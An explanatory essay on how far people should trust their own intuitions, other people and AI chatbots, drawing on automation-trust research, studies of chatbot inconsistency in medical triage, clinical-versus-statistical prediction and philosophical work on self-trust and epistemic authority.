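# How far to trust one's own intuition, other sources and AI systems

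## What it means to trust a source to the right degree

People take answers from their own memory and hunches, other people, books, instruments and, in the last few years, AI systems that reply to questions in ordinary language. These sources often disagree. Philosophers have long asked how far a person should trust each of them. For several decades, engineers have also treated this as a practical problem, studying how pilots and plant operators use automatic equipment. Psychologists and computer scientists now study it with AI systems.

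Suppose a woman gets a sudden, severe headache one evening. She feels that it will pass, but a doctor she phones tells her to go to hospital that night. She also types her symptoms into a chatbot, which advises her to see her GP during the week, so she has three conflicting views of what to do.

Each of the three is a *source*, meaning anything a person can take an answer from, including a thermometer or an old diary. Her feeling is an *intuition*, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning or awareness of the cues behind it. The chatbot is an *AI system*, a program that does something people normally need intelligence to do. More exactly, it is a large language model, which builds a reply piece by piece. At each step, it computes which word or part of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far and the patterns in a very large body of writing.

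Someone who packs a bag and leaves for the hospital on a doctor's advice is relying on the doctor. *Reliance* is acting on a source's answer or believing it, and an onlooker can often see it happen. *Trust* is the attitude behind it. She expects the doctor to be right, or to do their part, and so is willing to rely on them. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people use automatic equipment, makes the same distinction, noting that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a source without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues,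 2026) describes a study across several cultures in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. (Some philosophers hold that only people can be trusted in the full sense, and that machines can only be relied on.) Usage figures for a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that people trust it, and no evidence that they trust it to the right degree. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, makes the latter point about use, acceptance and delegation generally.

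### Default trust and unconditional trust

The woman trusts the doctor without ever having checked the doctor's record. Most everyday trust is like this, and Lee and See mention a reason why it often works: people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job. This kind of trust is *default trust*, which a person gives without prior proof and withdraws when evidence counts against the source. *Unconditional trust* is trust that no possible evidence would lower. The two usually look the same, since both kinds of patient do what the doctor advises. The difference shows when something goes wrong, for instance when a second doctor reads the scan differently.

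People who start out trusting a source can still notice when it fails. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected, and it would be rash to conclude much from it. But it fits the research they cite on trust between people, in which high-trust individuals were no more gullible than others.

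Nobody can sustain unconditional trust, which is a worse problem than gullibility. Suppose the woman trusted both the doctor and the chatbot unconditionally. The doctor's answer implies that she needs hospital care tonight, and the chatbot's implies that she doesn't. If she is certain of both, she gives probability 1 to a claim and probability 1 to its denial, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The same problem arises if she fixes her confidence in each answer at any level above 50%, whatever else she learns. At 90%, for example, she would be 90% confident that she needs the hospital tonight and 90% confident that she doesn't. She has to lower her trust in at least one of them, so she can't trust both unconditionally.

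Even someone who lets one source overrule all others can't trust it unconditionally when it gives conflicting answers. Their hunch on Saturday morning may differ from their hunch on Friday night, and a chatbot may give two answers to the same question. They then have to choose between the answers, and whatever rule they use, such as taking the later answer, the more frequent one or the one closer to a doctor's, is a condition on their trust.

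This is a practical worry with chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, most of them with help from 2024 language models. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

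Chatbots can give different answers when a question is reworded, even without the randomness they normally use to choose among likely next words. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed that randomness and put questions of fact and mathematics to 13 models in several wordings with the same meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points between wordings, but the answers to individual questions kept changing. In the worst combination of model and test, 47% of the questions got conflicting results. For factual questions, a refusal to answer counted as a separate result, so some of these conflicts are between an answer and a refusal, not between two different answers. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025.

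Later models look more consistent, though on an easier test that repeats each question in the same words. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) covers 270 questions about computer security and privacy, with ten answers to each. By a fairly lenient measure, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. Claude gave conflicting answers about whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. According to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and a validated domain name; according to another, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

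The contradiction argument shows only that trust in a source must be able to fall if the source can conflict with itself or with another trusted source. It does not establish how far trust should fall, or which of two conflicting sources should be trusted less. A source can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, like a clock that is always an hour slow.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See judge trust in a machine against what the machine can actually do. They call the match between the two *calibration*, an idea they credit to earlier work on automation, including a 1987 paper by Muir. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Their example of harm from overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before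 it ran aground. Their example of harm from distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. The same idea can be applied to any source. *Calibrated trust* then matches how reliable the source is on the kind of question asked.

Trust should match how reliable a source is on each kind of question, not only on average. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time about what a medicine is for and 60% of the time about how urgent a symptom is, and a user asks both kinds of question equally often. The chatbot is right 75% of the time overall, but a user who trusts it at 75% on every question trusts it too much about urgency and too little about medicines. This user lacks what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, which is trust that follows each of a system's functions rather than the system as a whole. They also want trust to have good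 *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust. Someone who trusts a specialist only slightly more than a stranger has poor resolution.

Medical chatbots show how uneven one source's reliability can be. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions, on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It did worse where the danger was less obvious, and it understated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies overall. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced that last figure to four cases, in which 33 of 64 answers understated the urgency. They gave six other models one version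 of each of these cases, with the original instructions, and 8 of 48 answers understated the urgency. All eight concerned the same case, an asthma attack described by symptoms and history alone. The models got both cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, right every time. So "more than half" is a poor guide to how often such tools fail in an emergency, but their reliability does vary, even between cases that a patient would not think to treat differently.

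Even the form of the question can change a model's answer. In another of their experiments, on a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 runs when it could reply freely and in 0 of 25 when it had to pick a letter from A to D. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. Free text isn't always safer, though. Across the 60 original cases, it scored slightly lower than the letter format, 78.7% against 81.8%.

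Reliability also changes over time, and Lee and See want trust to keep up with those changes (they call this *temporal specificity*). Developers update chatbots often, so a good record from spring may describe a system that nobody uses by autumn.

To calibrate her trust, a person needs information about how well a source has performed, how it works, and what its makers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. The woman with the headache has little of this information. She may know how her hunches about headaches have turned out, but probably not for headaches like this one. She knows roughly how doctors train. She may know nothing about the chatbot except that its answers usually read well.

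### Following advice and rejecting it

Trust is hard to observe directly, so many experiments record whether people follow advice and whether the advice was right. That gives four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
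| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a source's wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the terms this way for AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that over-reliance is usually unintentional. For example, a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole hasn't decided to tolerate the hole. One act can also involve both errors. If the doctor is right and the woman waits to see her GP because of the chatbot's answer, she over-relies on the chatbot and under-relies on the doctor.

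The table is hard to fill in because a person whose final answer agrees with the advice may have followed it or may have thought so all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. In these cases, they measure how often people switch to the advice when it is right and how often people keep their own answer when the advice is wrong.

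Someone who always follows a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, which may be far better than she could do alone. But she follows 100% of the correct advice and rejects 0% of the wrong advice. Someone who never follows the system scores 0% and 100% on these two measures, and someone who decides by tossing a coin scores 50% and 50% on average. If a person's choice to follow advice doesn't depend on whether it is right, the two scores add up to 100% on average. Only a higher total suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. Because the constant follower doesn't distinguish between them at all, Raees and Papangelis call her behaviour compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

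Always following an AI system is not necessarily a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues grant that if a system's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the system, whichever is better on average. They cite earlier work on automation that judged constant reliance appropriate when the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. Someone who always follows the system gives up any chance of doing better than it, but that chance exists only if some of its errors are recognisable.

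Trusting a source to the right degree also takes more skill than one might think. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 990 right. A user suspects 8 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 40 of the right ones. By the standard of the table she is very good, since she rejects 80% of the wrong answers and accepts 96% of the right ones. But if she overrules the system whenever she is suspicious, she gains 8 right answers and loses 40, which leaves her with 958. She would do better to accept every answer, and better still to check the 48 she suspects against another source. The more accurate the system, the stronger the case for checking a suspect answer rather than overruling it.

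Real users are often poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, 34.0% of the conditions that chatbots suggested to participants were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers. Participants had dropped many of the suggestions, but the ones they kept were barely more accurate than the ones they started with.

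There are four competing views on how the woman with the headache should decide how much to trust each source. On the first, she has to begin with her own faculties, because she uses them to judge everything else. On the second, she should defer to whichever source is most reliable. On the third, she should weigh every source as evidence, including her hunch. On the fourth, she may rely on AI systems but not trust them. Much of the disagreement is about facts: when intuition is accurate, whether people notice a machine's errors, which signs actually indicate reliability, what people risk by depending on one system, and what helps them rely on it better.

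## The view that trust begins with one's own faculties

When the woman with the headache phones the doctor, she uses her hearing to take in the advice, her memory to retain it and her reasoning to decide what to do about it. She needs these faculties even to reject the advice. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Foley observes that nobody could live anything like a normal life without largely trusting their own mind, and argues that nobody can prove their faculties reliable without first relying on them.

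### Why some self-trust comes before proof

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. The answer is useless because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses Reid's example to introduce *epistemically circular* arguments, which defend the reliability of a source with premises that come from that same source.

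Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, works through the case of perception. Someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. A friend can check by looking, but then she relies on her own eyes. She could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photograph. If a machine reads the photograph, someone has to look at the machine's display. Suppose she checks a large sample of such beliefs and finds that 97% of them are true. She now has a good track record for perception, but she relied on perception to check every belief in the sample.

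Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who trust their senses can predict and control much of what happens around them, and different observers usually agree, which would be odd if the senses were unreliable. But people learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that others agree by listening to them. Alston calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

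This argument is less blatantly circular than "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable". The friend takes the conclusion for granted in practice, by believing what she sees, but she never uses it as a premise. Alston argues that her track record can therefore still justify her in concluding that perception is reliable, provided that she didn't already need a justified belief in its reliability to trust her eyes. He thinks she didn't. If seeing a goldfinch can't justify believing it's there without a justified belief that eyesight is reliable, then the two together shouldn't be enough either without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. The demand has to stop somewhere, and Alston sees no reason not to stop it at the start. He accepts that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts their senses, since they would doubt the premises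 too.

A fortune-teller could use the same defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston later granted that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its believers can use a track record to show that it is. The entry also describes a case by Jonathan Vogel in which a driver, Roxanne, believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, though the reading is her only evidence about the tank. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her record contains no errors, but it is worthless as evidence of the gauge's reliability, even if the gauge is excellent.

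Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, and a fortune-teller's client could check a prediction by waiting to see what happens, but nobody has an equivalent check on perception, memory and reasoning all at once. This difference explains why trust without proof is reasonable for these faculties and not for a gauge, but it doesn't make the faculties any more reliable. Battaly reaches a similarly mixed verdict in *How damaging is epistemic circularity?*, arguing that the circle leaves people justified in believing what they perceive, and even in believing that perception is reliable, but prevents them from satisfactorily showing that it is.

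Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, finds in Foley an implicit argument that this initial trust is at least permissible. People can have a duty to avoid something only if they can avoid it. They can't form beliefs without using their faculties, so they have no duty to avoid using them. Fricker accepts this argument but points out that the permission is weak, since people can be free to use a faculty that often misleads them. Foley adds the condition that a person's beliefs should hold up when they reflect on them carefully, but he admits that a brain in a vat, deceived about almost everything, could also meet it. The best case for self-trust is therefore that people have no alternative, which a sceptic can accept.

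### When something seems true

A person who accepts this much still needs to know which beliefs to keep. The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends *phenomenal conservatism*, the principle that if something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it, as long as they have no reasons against it. Under Alston's similar rule for perception, people are justified in believing what their senses present to them unless they have overriding reasons not to. Huemer's principle also applies beyond perception, to things such as apparent memories, moral convictions and steps in a proof, but it guarantees only "some justification", which may not be enough for belief.

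Huemer argues that his critics depend on the principle themselves, since they choose premises that seem true to them. They can reply that only some of these appearances count, such as those from a reliable faculty.

If the headache seems harmless to the woman, the principle gives her some reason to think that it is. The doctor's advice over the phone is a reason against this and may outweigh hers. The principle is harder to defend in the case of a man whose headache seems harmless to him only because he badly wants to stay at home. If he doesn't know this about himself, the principle still gives him some justification for thinking that he is well, so his wish has helped to justify his belief. Defenders can answer that he loses this justification once he learns where the feeling came from. The same problem could arise when a chatbot's answer seems true to a reader mainly because it reads well.

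### From self-trust to trust in other people

If the woman trusts her own faculties without proof, demanding proof from everyone else may seem inconsistent. Fricker describes three positions that Foley distinguishes. An *epistemic egotist* never takes anyone's word for anything. An *epistemic egoist* takes a person's word only with evidence of that person's expertise. An *epistemic universalist*, as Foley is, treats anyone's belief as credible unless there is a reason not to.

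He relies on the facts that people have broadly similar mental equipment and get most of their beliefs in similar ways, as children from parents and teachers and later from the people around them. Someone who knows this and trusts her own opinions can't easily dismiss other people's, because hers came from the same kind of mind and often from the same people. Zagzebski argues for the same conclusion from the principle that one should treat like cases alike. As Fricker quotes her, other normal adults have the same natural desire for truth and the same general powers. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) adds that people often need others to find their own mistakes. Someone can reflect as carefully as possible and still miss a prejudice, especially one that the whole community shares, and it usually takes outsiders to notice it.

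Fricker thinks the argument fails. If I am reliable, anyone like me may be reliable too, but only if the likeness explains why I am reliable. Normal human faculties explain why almost anyone can tell whether it is raining. They don't explain why someone is right about what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, because that depends on training, care and experience, which vary from person to person. A shared upbringing sometimes helps. For example, if my school taught chemistry well, I have a reason to trust another former pupil about chemistry, but this doesn't give me a reason to trust people in general.

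Fricker also rejects the idea that people who trust themselves without evidence must trust others the same way. A man running from a predator may have to cross a rotten-looking bridge because it is his only escape, but he can consistently refuse to cross other rotten-looking bridges when nothing is chasing him. People have to rely on their own faculties in the same way, but they don't have to rely on any particular stranger's opinion. Fricker also denies that people owe one another belief as a form of respect. Respect, she argues, can be a reason to listen carefully to someone or to look into their credentials, but not a reason to think that what they say is true.

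In Fricker's view, trust in others usually comes from ordinary evidence about them. She can trust her doctor because she knows the doctor went to an excellent medical school. Comparing the doctor with herself does not help here, since patients go to doctors for knowledge they lack.

The bridge example refutes the demand for consistency alone, but Foley's point about upbringing is still partly right. Fricker herself accepts that everyone begins by trusting uncritically what others teach them, so people can check particular sources but never everything they have learnt from others at once. But she also cites experiments, described by the psychologist Paul Harris, in which quite young children rejected an authoritative adult's word when it conflicted with what they had seen. Fricker grants that people are generally reliable about dull everyday matters. Her dispute with Foley is over strangers'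 opinions on questions where people often go wrong.

Some philosophers think that Foley, Zagzebski and Fricker all describe self-trust too narrowly, as reliance on inner mechanisms such as eyesight and memory. They see self-trust as a relation to oneself as a person. A person, unlike her eyes, decides where to look, which evidence to doubt and when to get glasses. She can expect herself to do this well because she cares about the truth, and feel let down by herself after a sloppy mistake. They add that people who trust themselves in this way tend to learn more than people who merely rely on themselves. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and a person can care about the truth and still get it wrong. But on this account, self-trust gives people a standard to live up to, which includes checking their first impressions.

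### Faculties, hunches and the choice of whom to believe

The case for self-trust supports trusting our broad faculties by default, but its defenders also give examples in which that trust falls. Zagzebski describes someone who remembers turning off the sprinklers, hears them come on and immediately stops trusting the memory. She also discusses a father who can't accept overwhelming evidence that his son has died in a war. To keep believing his son is alive, he has to keep inventing reasons why each new source is mistaken, and by then he is no longer trying to find out the truth. Foley points out that a sceptic can assume, for the sake of argument, that human faculties are reliable and then try to show that those faculties produce evidence of their own unreliability. Unconditional self-trust would rule out accepting such evidence, however good it was.

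Once a person has a real reason to doubt a faculty, they can't use that same faculty to restore their trust in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doubts their colour vision and can't regain confidence by looking at more colours. They need help from another source, such as someone else's eyes.

A particular hunch is much easier to doubt than a whole faculty. The woman can't stop relying on memory and reasoning altogether, but she can withhold judgment on her feeling about the headache while she phones the doctor. Her hunches about headaches also aren't basic in Alston's sense, because she can write them down and compare them with what happens. Philosophers do often list "intuition" among the basic sources, but they usually mean the ability to see that a step in a proof follows. Finding out how often hunches turn out right takes evidence, which the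 argument from circularity doesn't provide.

She still has to decide for herself whether to believe the doctor. Even Zagzebski, who thinks that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons on a question, has people judge for themselves who is an authority. But this does not make her judgement more reliable than the doctor's, because choosing a good source is a different task from answering the question, and a person can be much better at it. Similarly, people use their eyes to read a thermometer, but the reading is still more accurate than their own estimate of the temperature.

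Suppose the woman is right about her symptoms 60% of the time. She can consult one of two doctors, one right 95% of the time and the other 75%, and she picks the better one 70% of the time. If she follows the doctor she picks, she is right 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89% of the time. Her choice of doctor is less reliable than either doctor, but she still does far better than she would alone. Her skill in choosing matters more when the weaker doctor is worse. If that doctor were right only 30% of the time, she would be right 75.5% of the time with the same skill.

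### Whether the argument extends to AI systems

Foley, Zagzebski and Fricker make these arguments about people, so applying them to AI systems takes some inference. A chatbot can write like a person, but it has no human brain or childhood. Zagzebski's version also appeals to a natural desire for truth, which a system that computes a likely next word doesn't obviously have.

Foley's point about shared origins fits better at first sight. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model and its user may owe some of their medical beliefs to the same textbooks. But the model has also learnt from novels, advertisements and quarrels on forums. It also hasn't formed its beliefs the way a person does, because it didn't grow up testing what it read against daily life, as a child does when she hears that the stove is cold and then touches it.

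Similar answers are also weak evidence of similar reliability. Gemini's advice in one of the asthma cases depended on whether it could reply freely or had to choose a lettered option, whereas a doctor who knew that the patient needed emergency care would presumably say so in either format. Fricker's condition explains why it is a mistake to infer reliability from the likeness, since the fluency that doctors and chatbots share when they write about asthma isn't what makes doctors right about it.

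These differences mean that AI systems don't inherit the default trust that Foley would give to a human stranger. They aren't a reason to distrust AI systems, just as a thermometer's unlikeness to a person is no reason to distrust thermometers. On Fricker's view, the stranger doesn't get that default trust either, at least on questions where people often go wrong. The woman should therefore ask what evidence she has that the doctor gets this kind of question right, and ask the same about the chatbot.

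## The view that one should defer to the most reliable source

Suppose the woman with the headache has good evidence that the doctor is usually right about headaches and that she herself is right less often. She still feels that the pain will pass. On the second of the four views, she should give that feeling no weight, not even as a small reason to stay at home, and believe what the doctor believes.

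### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers call this *preemption*, letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons rather than adding the verdict to them. The idea comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who used it to explain political authority. When two neighbours take a dispute to an arbitrator, they agree to do what she decides. If they treated her decision as one more argument to weigh against the others, there would be little point in going to her. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarises Raz's test for who has authority. Roughly, an official has authority over a citizen if the citizen is more likely to do what his own reasons support by following her directives than by working it out for himself.

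Zagzebski applies both ideas to belief. An *epistemic authority* is a source much better placed than oneself to reach the truth in some domain. A person should treat a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by trying to settle the question herself. Its verdict then replaces all her other reasons on that question, including those that support the verdict. Zagzebski allows that an object such as a GPS can be an authority, though she thinks trust between people makes human authority stronger.

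Her argument for preemption is about track records and comes from Raz's example of buying and selling shares. Suppose an adviser picks shares better than her client does. If the client follows her advice except when he has a strong hunch against it, he replaces some of her choices with his own, which are worse on average, so he makes less money than he would by ignoring his hunches.

### How often the better source wins a disagreement

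Take a source that is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a person who is right about 70% of them. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the source is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, they would on average do as follows:

| | Person is right | Person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Source is right** | 630 | 270 |
| **Source is wrong** | 70 | 30 |

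The person and the source disagree on 340 questions, and the source is right on 270 of these, or about 79%. If she always follows the source, she gets 900 answers right. If she sides with herself in one disagreement out of ten, chosen at random, she gains 7 right answers and loses 27, which leaves her with 880. If she does so in half of them, she gets 800 right.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of independence. Even in the best case for the person, where she is right every time the source is wrong, she is right in only 100 disagreements and the source in 300. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the source is right in an even larger share of their disagreements.

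To do better than the source, she needs a cue for when to overrule it. In the table, the source is right in 270 disagreements and wrong in 70, so the cue must be more than 270/70 (about 3.9) times as likely when the source is wrong as when it is right. Suppose she feels suspicious in 60% of the disagreements where the source is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. Her suspicion is evidence against the source, since it is three times as likely when the source is wrong. But if she acts on it, she gains 42 right answers and loses 54. If she felt suspicious in only 10% of the disagreements where the source is right, she would lose only 27 and finish ahead of the source, with 915 right answers.

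The more reliable the source, the better the cue has to be. In the earlier example of a system that is right 99% of the time, the user was about 20 times as likely to suspect a wrong answer as a right one. She would have had to be more than 99 times as likely for her suspicions to be right more often than not. Whether people have cues this good is a question for experiments.

### Clinicians and statistical formulas

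In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success at university or violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl attributed this partly to systematic errors by the clinicians. For example, when discussing a patient, they tended to ignore how common the outcome was among patients in general.

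In 1970, Lewis Goldberg published a study that compared 29 clinicians with formulas built from their own judgements. The clinicians had tried to tell from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients with independent diagnoses. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and made a formula for each clinician from these weights. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

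This result is surprising because each formula contained only one clinician's usual way of weighing the scales. But a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile, and people often don't. Kahneman and Klein think this inconsistency is the only plausible explanation, and they cite a large 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the same effect across many studies of judgement. When the clinicians departed from their usual rule, they may have thought they had noticed something special about the patient, but on average these departures made their judgements worse.

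Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) compiled a much larger set of comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two performed about equally well in many of the studies, so Meehl's early review makes formulas look more dominant than they are. But someone who has to choose between them without knowing more should choose the formula.

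These studies mostly compare a formula alone with a clinician alone. They are weaker evidence about a clinician who sees the formula's answer and only occasionally overrules it, and Meehl himself thought overruling it was sometimes right. He imagined an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

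A broken leg is an excellent cue by the standard of the previous section. At 90%, the professor goes to the cinema nine times for every time he stays at home, so a cue that justifies predicting he'll stay at home must be more than nine times as likely on the nights he stays as on the nights he goes. A freshly broken leg easily meets that standard. It's also a plain fact that the equation didn't take into account, and anyone can see how it affects the outcome. A clinician who overrules a formula because a patient "seems different" usually has no such fact. The exception is therefore narrow, and people who use it freely will predict no better than Meehl's clinicians did.

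### Why one's own evidence may already be in the verdict

The track-record argument shows that people should seldom prefer their own answer to a better source's, but not that they should ignore their own answer altogether. In the table, the person and the source agree on 660 questions and are right on 630, or about 95%. When they disagree, the source is right only 79% of the time. So a person who knows these figures should be more confident in the source's answer when she has reached the same answer herself. If she sets her own opinion aside, she will be 90% confident whether or not they agree.

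This difference can matter in practice. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's argument for it. As Zagzebski explains his objection, an investor can only sell the shares or keep them, but someone who wants to know whether something is true can also suspend judgement. Suppose a false belief is five times as bad as a true belief is good. On the 1,000 questions, someone who always believes the source scores 900 minus five times 100, which is 400. Someone who believes the source only when the two agree, and otherwise suspends judgement, scores 630 minus five times 30, which is 480.

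Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that people should then do the same. But this helps only if the authority has doubts about the questions on which she and the person disagree. Zagzebski also grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

Constantin and Grundmann give a better defence of preemption in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that learning what an authority believes gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence, and done it better. If the doctor has taken the headache into account, the woman's own reading of her symptoms is a worse reading of the same facts, and she would be counting those facts twice if she weighed her reading against the doctor's advice.

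Constantin and Grundmann regard this as a case of *undercutting defeat*, in which new information shows that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Grundmann argues that a layperson's reasons lose their force in the same way. If she adds them to the expert's verdict, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. Since the expert is the better judge of the evidence, the change will most likely be for the worse.

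On this account, the errors in the table aren't independent. Suppose instead that the person's opinion is an imperfect copy of the source's, and matches it 75% of the time whether the source is right or wrong. She is still right about 70% of the questions. But the source is now right 90% of the time whether or not they agree, so her opinion adds nothing and she is right to ignore it. Whether preemption is correct therefore depends largely on whether she has any information that the source hasn't already used.

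According to Grundmann, an expert's verdict replaces a layperson's reasons only if she has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks. There must also be no reason to think that the expert has relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support more than one answer. Even then, the verdict replaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's field. If she knows of a broken leg that the expert hasn't heard about, the first condition isn't met, so Grundmann's view already includes Meehl's exception.

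### AI preemptionism

The same argument can be made about machines. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term *AI Preemptionism* for the view that when a user recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. He thinks some systems could be authorities in this sense, because what matters is their reliability, not whether they have beliefs.

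Lange explains why deferring looks even more attractive with AI systems than with human experts. Some systems are extremely accurate at narrow tasks. They don't get tired, they lack some human biases, and they give more reproducible answers. They can also improve quickly, while a doctor needs many years to become an expert. They have no career or social standing to protect, which may reduce conflicts of interest. Goldberg's result supports part of this case, since his formulas beat the clinicians through consistency alone.

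Each of these advantages has limits when the system is a general chatbot. Its answers can depend on how a question is worded and, Lange notes, on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Its track record goes out of date as the system rapidly improves. A chatbot has no career to advance, but the company that sells it has commercial interests. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. He considers the closest to be narrow tools, such as programs for reading medical images that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and that let doctors question odd results. He rejects AI Preemptionism in favour of treating a system's output as one reason among others.

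### When the authority is wrong

Authorities can be wrong, and they may not know something that the person asking knows. The woman may have hit her head that afternoon, for example, and forgotten to mention it on the phone. Under Grundmann's first condition, she doesn't have to set this fact aside, because the doctor hasn't considered it. It would be better for her to tell the doctor and ask again, so that the doctor's verdict is based on it too.

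Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI systems. People who know that a system is usually right may assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and they often can't see whether it has. With a chatbot, this assumption is often false. A doctor who examines the woman may notice a drooping eyelid, but a chatbot that gets only a typed message has to rely on what she chose to mention. So Grundmann's first condition will fail more often for chatbots than for doctors who see their patients, even if the chatbots judge the facts they are given just as well.

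A harder case is an answer that seems absurd. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient can withdraw his judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann objects that he can't do this on the basis of his own medical opinions, because the doctor's verdict has left them with no weight. But the patient can still infer that other doctors would disagree, since he would have heard about such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them. In other cases, a layperson can point out a contradiction in what an expert says, or use knowledge from a different field. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, physics gives people enough reason to doubt it.

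Grundmann thinks people shouldn't reject experts' claims merely because they sound absurd, since some absurd-sounding claims are true. One of his examples is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. In studies, about 85% of people refuse to switch, because they think the chances are equal. But the first choice is right only a third of the time, so switching wins the other two thirds.

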